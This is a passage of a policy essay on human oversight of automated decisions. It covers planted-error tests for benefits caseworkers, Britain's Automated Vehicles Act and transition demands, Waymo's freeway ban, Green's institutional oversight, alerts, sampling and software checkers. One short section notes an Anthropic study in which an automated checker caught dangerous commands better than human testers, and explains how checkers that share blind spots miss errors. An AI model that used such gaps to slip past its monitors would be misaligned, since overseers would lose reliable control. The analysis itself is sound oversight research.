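A benefits office that wanted direct evidence could combine planted errors with two smaller checks. Suppose it has 20 caseworkers who each review 300 recommendations a day, and the software is wrong in 1 per cent of them.

Each caseworker gets one planted error a day, at an unpredictable time. This raises the share of wrong recommendations she sees only from 1 to about 1.3 per cent, so the test stays close to ordinary work. In a quarter with 60 working days, she sees 60 planted errors, and all the caseworkers in the office together see 1,200.

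The planted files come from a library of 300, all based on mistakes that past appeals uncovered. Each file goes to four caseworkers a quarter, and nobody sees the same one twice in a year. The claimants in these files are invented and the software cannot pay them or write to them, so a missed error harms no one. Caseworkers know that the office plants errors but not when. After each planted file, the caseworker gets a message with the result, so she knows whether she caught the mistake. An outside auditor should choose the files, because the agency would benefit from easy ones.

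The regulator sets a minimum hit rate of 60 per cent and a maximum false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. If a missed error does ten times the harm of a wrong override, a reviewer who just meets those limits does much more good than harm. The limits are still a political choice, because at a 60 per cent hit rate, 24 of the 60 errors the software makes each day would get past the office.

A caseworker passes if she catches at least 43 of her 60 planted errors. Someone who catches 60 per cent of errors on average would pass about 4 per cent of the time, and someone who catches 80 per cent would pass about 96 per cent of the time. The auditor also checks each type of error across the office, because a team could catch every missing certificate and reach a good total while overlooking every case in which the software had merged two people's records.

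Planted errors don't measure false alarms, so a senior officer re-decides 50 of each caseworker's real overrides. Suppose a caseworker overturned 286 of her 18,000 recommendations, and 31 of the 50 overrides checked were wrong. That suggests she overturned about 177 correct recommendations, which is about 1 per cent of the total and just within the limit. A sample of 50 gives only a rough estimate, so the officer would check more overrides before drawing conclusions about her.

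The other check covers mistakes that nobody thought to plant. Each quarter, someone who cannot see the software's answer decides 300 approved cases from scratch. If none of the 300 was wrong, the office can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of its approved decisions are wrong. The sample is too small to assess individual supervisors, but the office can add any new kind of error it finds to the library.

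At ten minutes for each re-decided case and 96 seconds for each planted one, the scheme takes about 250 hours a quarter, plus the time needed to prepare the files. The caseworkers spend 9,600 hours a quarter on review.

The response should depend on how many reviewers fail. Even if all 20 caseworkers truly catch 80 per cent of errors, about one will miss the threshold each quarter by chance. A first failure should therefore lead to coaching and another quarter of tests, with no effect on pay. The airport data support this caution. Buser and colleagues found that it took an average of 481 planted images per screener to rank individuals with the reliability ideally needed for decisions about their jobs, far more than the 60 used here.

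If five or more caseworkers fail in the same quarter, bad luck is a very unlikely explanation, and the agency should examine the job before it blames the staff. It could halve the caseload, give caseworkers information that the software lacks, or have them decide before they see the recommendation, and then repeat the test. Until the office passes, a caseworker's approval should not be enough for the software to stop or refuse a payment. If caseworkers still fail with fewer files and better information, the agency can no longer count their review as a safeguard, and it must protect claimants another way or stop using the software for these decisions.

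## Rules that do without a constant monitor

A benefits office whose caseworkers keep failing such tests needs a safeguard that does not depend on them catching errors as they happen. Lawmakers and scholars have proposed several, and Britain has developed one of them furthest, in its law on self-driving cars.

### The British test for self-driving

A driver who uses a Level 2 system has to watch the road while the car steers. The law could instead let her look away, but only in a car that is safe when nobody is watching. In *Automated Vehicles* (2022), the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission recommended that British law treat a car as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally even when no individual is monitoring the road, the vehicle or the way it drives.

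Their main reason was the research on passive monitoring. They argued that once the law allows a person to look away, it cannot fairly punish her for missing something. They also cited a warning from two safety researchers about systems that fail often enough to be dangerous but "not often enough to keep the supervisor alert and engaged". Finally, they argued that carmakers would work harder to build cars that need no monitoring if the law gave those cars a clear advantage over cars that need it.

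The person in the driving seat of a self-driving car doesn't have to monitor it, but she may still have to take over the driving. The Law Commissions distinguished monitoring from being receptive to a signal, since someone can hear a fire alarm without watching for it. The car may therefore issue a *transition demand*, a signal to take over within a set time. The demand has to reach her through several senses, including touch, so that a deaf person who is not looking at the dashboard will notice it. It also has to give her enough time to understand what is happening on the road. If she does not respond, the car has to reduce the danger, at least by stopping in its lane with its hazard lights flashing. Some of those consulted wanted the car to leave the traffic, but even a human driver can't always do that on a motorway with no hard shoulder.

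Other countries expect more of a person who is not driving.

| Rule | What she must respond to besides a demand to take over |
|---|---|
| SAE's description of Level 3 | Evident vehicle failures, such as a tyre blow-out |
| German law | "Obvious circumstances" in which the system should no longer be in use |
| French law | Orders from traffic officers, and emergency vehicles |
| The Law Commissions' test | No event on the road |

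The Law Commissions feared that regulators would base such lists on what the software cannot handle, regardless of whether a distracted person could. Tyre blow-outs killed 612 people in the United States in 2019, and even attentive drivers often react badly to them. Someone listening to loud music may not hear a siren. Under the British test, the car must recognise a flood or an ambulance that it cannot deal with and issue a demand.

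### The Automated Vehicles Act

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* adopted this approach with slightly different wording. Under the Act, a car travels autonomously if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it "with a view to immediate intervention". Under a literal reading, an owner could change her car's legal status by watching the road in case she had to intervene. The explanatory notes, *Commentary on provisions of Act* (2024), avoid that result by describing a car that nobody *needs* to monitor.

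The Act calls the person in the driving seat a *user-in-charge*. While the car drives itself, she commits no offence because of how it drives. She loses this protection when the time to take over runs out, whether or not she has responded. She keeps it if the offence results from the car's failure to deal safely with her not responding. She also keeps it if she takes over, drives as well as a careful and competent driver could, and still cannot avoid an offence that results from what the car did before. In court she has to prove that she was a user-in-charge and that her time had not run out, so she will depend on the car's records.

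A company takes general responsibility for keeping the car up to the standard, and the transport minister can suspend the car's authorisation if it breaks traffic law. This arrangement is nearly the reverse of Elish's moral crumple zone. But it gives up a form of accountability that many victims value, because driving that could send a person to prison becomes a matter between a company and its regulator.

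The Act also covers journeys with nobody at the controls. For these, a licensed operator must take general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems. Some duty to supervise remains, but it falls on an organisation, which can combine staff, alerts and software to fulfil it.

No car in Britain has this status yet. The minister cannot authorise one until both Houses of Parliament approve a statement of safety principles. Lightwood told Parliament in June that the government would present the statement in 2027 (*New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, 2026). The government plans to have the detailed regulations ready by the second half of that year, according to its *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence*.

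A separate permit scheme has allowed passenger trials without a driver since 15 May 2026. Popa (2026) reports in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that by early September no operator had finished even the scheme's first stage in London. Uber and the British company Wayve started London's first robotaxi service that month under ordinary minicab licences instead. Each car has a licensed driver who must be ready to intervene and is legally responsible for the journey, which is the kind of monitoring the Act was meant to make unnecessary.

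Requiring a monitor may even leave an injured person worse off. Under a 2018 law, the insurer of a car that was driving itself must compensate victims without proof of fault, but only if nobody needed to monitor the car. *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026), by the law firm Anthony Gold, argues that a required safety driver probably takes the car outside this rule. The victim might then have to prove that someone was negligent.

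### How long people need to take over

UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers self-driving systems that keep a car in its lane on motorway-type roads. The car must give the person at least ten seconds to take over and must bring itself to a safe stop if she does not. The British Act does not specify a number of seconds. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025) describes ten seconds as an international benchmark, but adds that a broader UN regulation, then in draft, left each manufacturer to justify its own figure.

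The Law Commissions report that a British research review found no single accepted takeover time, although some earlier reviews had judged ten seconds adequate. Experiments suggest this is because takeover times vary widely. In 2017 Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton had 26 people take back control of a simulated car on a motorway, with no emergency. The typical driver needed about four and a half seconds after watching the system and about six after reading a magazine, but the slowest needed more than 20. Under a ten-second limit, the slowest would have been legally responsible for the car for more than ten seconds before they had control.

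A driver can also have control without yet driving well. In an earlier simulator experiment, Natasha Merat and colleagues found that drivers' steering took around 35 to 40 seconds to settle after they took over. A regulator that measures only how soon someone takes the wheel would miss most of that period.

A longer limit would accommodate drivers who are slow to take over, but the car would have to foresee the problem sooner. At 70 miles an hour, a car covers about 313 metres in ten seconds and about 780 in 25. It can easily predict the end of a motorway at that distance, but not a ladder falling off a lorry. Transition demands therefore suit planned endings and problems that develop slowly. In a sudden emergency, the car has to cope alone, so a regulator should not count the person as a backup.

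A demand to take over alerts people to a rare event they might otherwise miss, but it does not restore lost skill. Some respondents to the Law Commissions doubted that anyone could safely take over a moving car without far more than ten seconds' notice, because people who rarely drive get worse at it. In December 2025 the Department for Transport was still asking for evidence on how well people resume control. The draft safety principles do not settle the matter, because the UK Government's 2026 consultation paper, *Automated Vehicles*, leaves safety during the handover to other parts of the rules.

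### Failures that the car does not notice

A car can issue a transition demand only if it detects that it is in difficulty, and some driverless cars in California recently failed to do so. On 5 November 2026 three driverless Waymo taxis entered an active construction zone on a freeway near Burlingame. The next day another tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic in San Francisco. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the company's driverless cars from all Californian freeways on 11 November, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

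Waymo had already tried to correct the fault in June, when it recalled nearly 3,900 cars because their software had failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones. A passenger whose car made this error in May told CBS News that he had seen construction signs, lights and police in the distance, and that the car sped up. He had no duty to watch the road, but he noticed what the software had missed or misjudged.

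His account shows what can be lost when a rule doesn't require a monitor. It is weaker evidence that a monitor would have helped, because a frightened passenger on a single ride is more alert than an employee on her 500th. Nobody was hurt in the November construction-zone incidents. LBC's *Transport Secretary discusses London trials of self-driving Waymo cars amid California ban* reports Waymo's claim that its cars have 95 per cent fewer crashes that cause serious injury. A car can be much safer than human drivers on average and still make mistakes that almost any human would avoid. The British standard, which compares cars with careful and competent drivers, will need to cover specific situations such as roadworks as well as overall crash rates.

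Waymo suspended its paid freeway rides in every market but kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Human monitoring thus returned temporarily while the company works on the fault. Temporary monitoring is easier to defend than permanent monitoring because the company can limit the mileage, choose the routes and train a few people for a failure it already knows about.

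### Evidence and public approval before use

The British Act requires a company to show that a car is safe before anyone may stop watching it. Green's proposal, which he calls institutional oversight, would set a similar burden of proof for government algorithms.

In the first stage, an agency would write a report to justify using the algorithm at all. It would have to show that the use crosses no "red line", that the decision does not depend too heavily on human discretion, and that the algorithm is accurate and fair without a supervisor. If the agency also plans to rely on supervisors, it would need experimental evidence that they can do the job. Green suggests testing supervision first on lay people, who are cheaper to recruit, and then on the officials who will use the algorithm. After adoption, the agency would keep monitoring these officials, for example by checking whether they override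 the algorithm more often for one racial group than for another. Green found no existing policy that required testing people and algorithms together before use.

In the second stage, the agency publishes the report and cannot use the algorithm until the public or an elected body approves. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires city departments to explain a proposed use of surveillance technology to the city council and obtain its consent. For state and federal agencies, Green suggests the American procedure for new regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposal, takes comments and answers them.

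In the first stage, the caseworker's agency would have to run something like the planted-error test before buying the software. Managers could no longer cite her presence as a safeguard unless they had shown that she catches errors. If they bought the software without that evidence, under Green's proposal they could not shift the blame to her afterwards.

Small agencies may have neither the staff nor enough cases for a good experiment. Agencies that use the same software could share results, but Green notes that officials' responses depend on local details, so one office's results may not hold in another. He proposes limiting the full procedure to high-stakes decisions, which would reduce the burden without removing it.

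Delay can also hurt people. Suppose an office makes 6,000 decisions a day, and new software would cut the share of wrong ones from 5 to 3 per cent. Each working day of delay gives 120 more people a wrong decision, which adds up to 15,000 over a review of 125 working days. But the office can know this only if someone has measured the software's error rate. The same delay to MIDAS, Michigan's system for accusing benefit claimants of fraud, would have spared thousands of people. A limited trial in which officials also decide every case independently could produce the evidence with less risk to claimants.

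Capture is harder to prevent. The agency that wants the software writes the report, probably with help from the company selling it, and few claimants have time to read a technical appendix. Companies and well-funded groups can dominate a public consultation. Green concedes that how to get the public to take part in such decisions is still an open problem. An independent body could run the experiments and choose the test cases, though the politicians in charge of the agency could still ignore the results. Even a captured process would leave a public record of what the agency had promised, which a claimant's lawyer could use later.

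### Stating what the human is for

Crootof, Kaminski and Price describe a different mistake. Lawmakers who worry about a machine's weaknesses often add a human to supply the missing strengths. They call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after engineers' old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Combining the two creates weaknesses, such as automation bias, that neither the person nor the machine has alone. They therefore argue that the law should regulate the person and the machine as one system, and state which of the paper's nine purposes the person is there to serve.

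The purpose of having a caseworker then determines what her job is. If she is there to correct errors, the agency has to give her time and independent evidence, and test whether she catches them. If she is there to hear claimants, the agency could have her phone them instead of approving recommendations on a screen, and she might learn that a medical certificate has gone missing. The agency would then no longer judge her work by how well she spots wrong recommendations.

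The British Act partly follows this approach. It limits the user-in-charge's driving role to answering transition demands, and it sets requirements for the signal she receives, the time she has to respond and what the car does if she doesn't. The draft safety principles follow the approach less well, because they assess the car's driving separately from the handover. A car that drives well but hands over control badly could still satisfy them, so the remaining regulations will have to prevent this.

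Lawmakers who state a purpose for human oversight have to admit what they are giving up, which may be why they so often avoid stating one. A parliament can agree on "human oversight" while its members disagree about whether the human should improve accuracy, protect jobs or reassure voters. Purposes can also conflict, since a caseworker who has to hear every claimant cannot also keep decisions fast. Regulators would also need to understand each workplace well enough to judge whether the human's job suits its stated purpose, which takes more expertise than checking that a supervisor has been named.

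### Supervision prompted by alerts

A supervisor who responds to alerts does not have to find the rare failure herself. Developers of driverless cars told the Law Commissions that their remote assistants already work this way, responding to alerts rather than watching each vehicle. An assistant might, for example, confirm that a car may mount the pavement to let an ambulance pass. The Law Commissions had first thought that a car could count as self-driving while someone monitored it remotely, but later concluded that the same test should apply whether that person is in the car or elsewhere.

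Alerts could help the caseworker too. Suppose her software flags its 30 least certain recommendations, and two of the day's three errors are among them. If she reviews only those, she has 16 minutes for each file instead of 96 seconds, and one recommendation in 15 is wrong instead of one in 100. An ideal observer with a sensitivity (d′) of 2 would catch 37 per cent of the flagged errors. If the extra time raised her d′ to 3, she would catch 73 per cent, or about 1.5 of the day's three errors, compared with 0.3 when she reviewed everything. This estimate may be too high, because files that are hard for the software may also be hard for her.

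Nobody reviews the third error, because the software registered no uncertainty and so raised no alert. Similarly, a car that fails to recognise a construction zone issues no demand for the driver to take over.

The number of errors that reach her also depends on who sets the threshold. The earlier rule for when review is worthwhile also works for a single file if you replace the system's overall error rate with the chance that the recommendation for that file is wrong.

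Suppose a reviewer catches 60 per cent of errors and wrongly overturns 1 per cent of correct decisions, and each check costs £5. If a mistake costs a claimant £1,000, the software should flag every file with more than about a 2.5 per cent chance of error. If the agency counts only the £50 it spends on handling a complaint, the threshold rises to 18 per cent, and the agency would skip many files that are worth checking from the claimant's point of view. A regulator should therefore set the losses used in the calculation, or at least make the agency publish them. It also has to check that files with a stated 5 per cent chance of error are wrong about 5 per cent of the time.

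Alerts can also arrive all at once. CBS News reports that Waymo's cars shut down during a power cut in San Francisco. The Department for Transport has asked how many vehicles one assistant should support, and the average rate of alerts is a poor guide to that. If one assistant supports 20 cars, all 20 send alerts at once and each alert takes three minutes to handle, the last car waits 57 minutes. An operator has to plan for the worst hour, when staff are also most likely to dismiss a real problem, as Citigroup's staff did.

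### Reviewing samples afterwards

An organisation can have people check a random sample of finished decisions to find some of the errors that raised no alert. The sample must be random rather than drawn from complaints, because people the software wrongly paid rarely complain, and many it wrongly refused never learn why.

Sampling quickly reveals a system that is often wrong. Of the fraud accusations MIDAS made without human review, 93 per cent were wrong, so a random sample of ten would on average have contained about nine false ones. Rare faults take longer to find. Suppose a software update merges two people's records in one case per thousand, or six of the 6,000 decisions an office makes each day. If staff check 100 random cases a day and recognise the fault four times out of five when they see it, they will take an average of 12 or 13 working days to find the first example. By then the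 update will have affected about 75 people.

At ten minutes a case, this takes about 17 hours of staff time a day, compared with 160 hours for reviewing every case for 96 seconds. Sampling also gives the reviewer time to decide each case without seeing the software's answer, which reduces automation bias. But the review usually comes too late for the people in the sample. Even if the office pays back a wrongly stopped benefit, it cannot undo an eviction. A law that relies on sampling should at least require the agency to search for everyone affected by a newly discovered fault and reopen their cases without waiting for appeals.

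### Software that checks software

A second program can check every decision at once without getting tired. Unlike a human searcher, it does not miss a larger share of errors when they become rare. To test it, an examiner can run ten thousand planted errors through it overnight. In Anthropic's study, the automated checker stopped far more of the dangerous commands than the human testers did.

A good score on planted errors can mislead if the checker and the system share blind spots. Suppose the benefits software makes 100 errors and a checker catches 90 per cent of planted errors. If it does equally well on real errors, ten will remain. But if half of the real errors come from badly scanned documents that both programs misread in the same way, the checker will miss all 50 of those and five of the others, leaving 55. Its score on planted errors would not show this unless some of the planted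 errors also came from bad scans.

Using a different supplier for the checker helps only if the two products really differ. Both companies may have trained their models on similar data, and both programs may read the same faulty file. A checker with its own source of evidence, such as the hospital's record of a medical certificate, offers better protection. Examiners should also take the errors they use in tests from appeals and random samples, which can uncover mistakes that neither program would recognise.

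Software and people can work well in sequence. If the same checker also flags 1 per cent of the 9,900 correct decisions, it sends 189 files to a human reviewer, of which 90 are wrong. Nearly half of the files she sees need correcting, so the prevalence effect largely disappears. She can also spend far longer on each file. But she still depends on whoever set the checker's threshold for flagging a file, and the agency still needs to review random samples of the files the checker passed.

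If the agency removes the human reviewer altogether, the second program may reduce errors, but it cannot take responsibility or show claimants that someone has considered their case. An automatic check may be the only kind that works for an emergency brake or a trading limit, where no person could intervene in time, but a benefits decision can usually wait a day for a person to review it.

### Forbidding the use

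A law can forbid the use of systems that are too unreliable to act alone and that no available supervisor can make reliable enough. To apply that test, an agency also needs to know how accurately people do the job without the system. If software is wrong in 5 per cent of cases, the reviewer in the earlier example, who catches 60 per cent of errors, reduces the rate to 2.95 per cent. That is an improvement if officials working alone are wrong 4 per cent of the time, but if they are wrong 2 per cent of the time, the agency has no accuracy-based reason to use the software.

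California's restriction on Waymo is a ban of this practical kind. It bars the company's taxis from freeways but still allows them on city streets, and the state will lift it once Waymo shows that it has corrected the fault. The British minister can similarly suspend a car's authorisation while investigating whether it is still safe.

Green's red lines would ban police facial recognition and predictive policing because he considers them unjust, even if they became more accurate. Several American jurisdictions have banned or suspended such uses. The EU's AI Act prohibits some practices, such as social scoring by public authorities. But Green notes that the original proposal allowed most of the uses that 62 civil-society organisations had wanted banned, and classed them as high-risk. The conditions for high-risk uses included human oversight. A supervision requirement can thus be a political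 compromise between allowing a use and banning it, even when nobody has shown that supervision would remove the objection.

Banning an algorithm also harms people if the human alternative is slow or biased. Green replies that an agency that rejects an algorithm need not keep its old procedure, because many other reforms are possible. This is convincing only if the agency has the money and the will to carry one out. Lawmakers who ban an algorithm for practical reasons should therefore specify what evidence would lift the ban. If they ban it because it is unjust, they should state openly that no test result would lift the ban.

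### Which premise each option rejects

Few of these options require people to get better at watching for rare failures. Most avoid the catch-22 by rejecting some other part of the argument, and each loses something that supervision was supposed to provide.

| Option | Assumption it rejects | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| British self-driving test | The law must make someone watch | A person on the spot who might catch a failure the car misses, and a driver to hold responsible |
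| Green's institutional oversight | A supervisor is enough to justify using a system | Correction of individual decisions, unless the agency proves that its staff can do it |
| Stating the human's purpose | Supervision always means catching errors | Any purpose that the law leaves out |
| Alerts | The supervisor must find failures herself | Correction of the system's confident mistakes |
| Samples after the event | Supervision must stop each failure | Protection for the first people harmed, and individual attention |
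| Software checkers | The supervisor must be human | Human reasons, respect for the person affected, and a responsible decision-maker |
| Prohibition | The law should permit the system | No purpose of supervision, because people decide, but all the benefits of the system |

An agency can combine several of these approaches so that one covers what another misses. In the benefits office, a checker could select suspicious files for a caseworker with time to investigate, while a colleague decides a random sample of the rest from scratch. Neither review would give every claimant a hearing, so the office would also need an appeals officer who can change the outcome.

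Cars allow fewer combinations, because neither a remote assistant who helps a stopped taxi nor an engineer who studies last week's journeys can reverse a collision. A law that lets people stop watching the road must therefore require more proof of safety before the car goes into service, and regulators must be ready to withdraw permission as soon as the car shows a fault it cannot detect itself.
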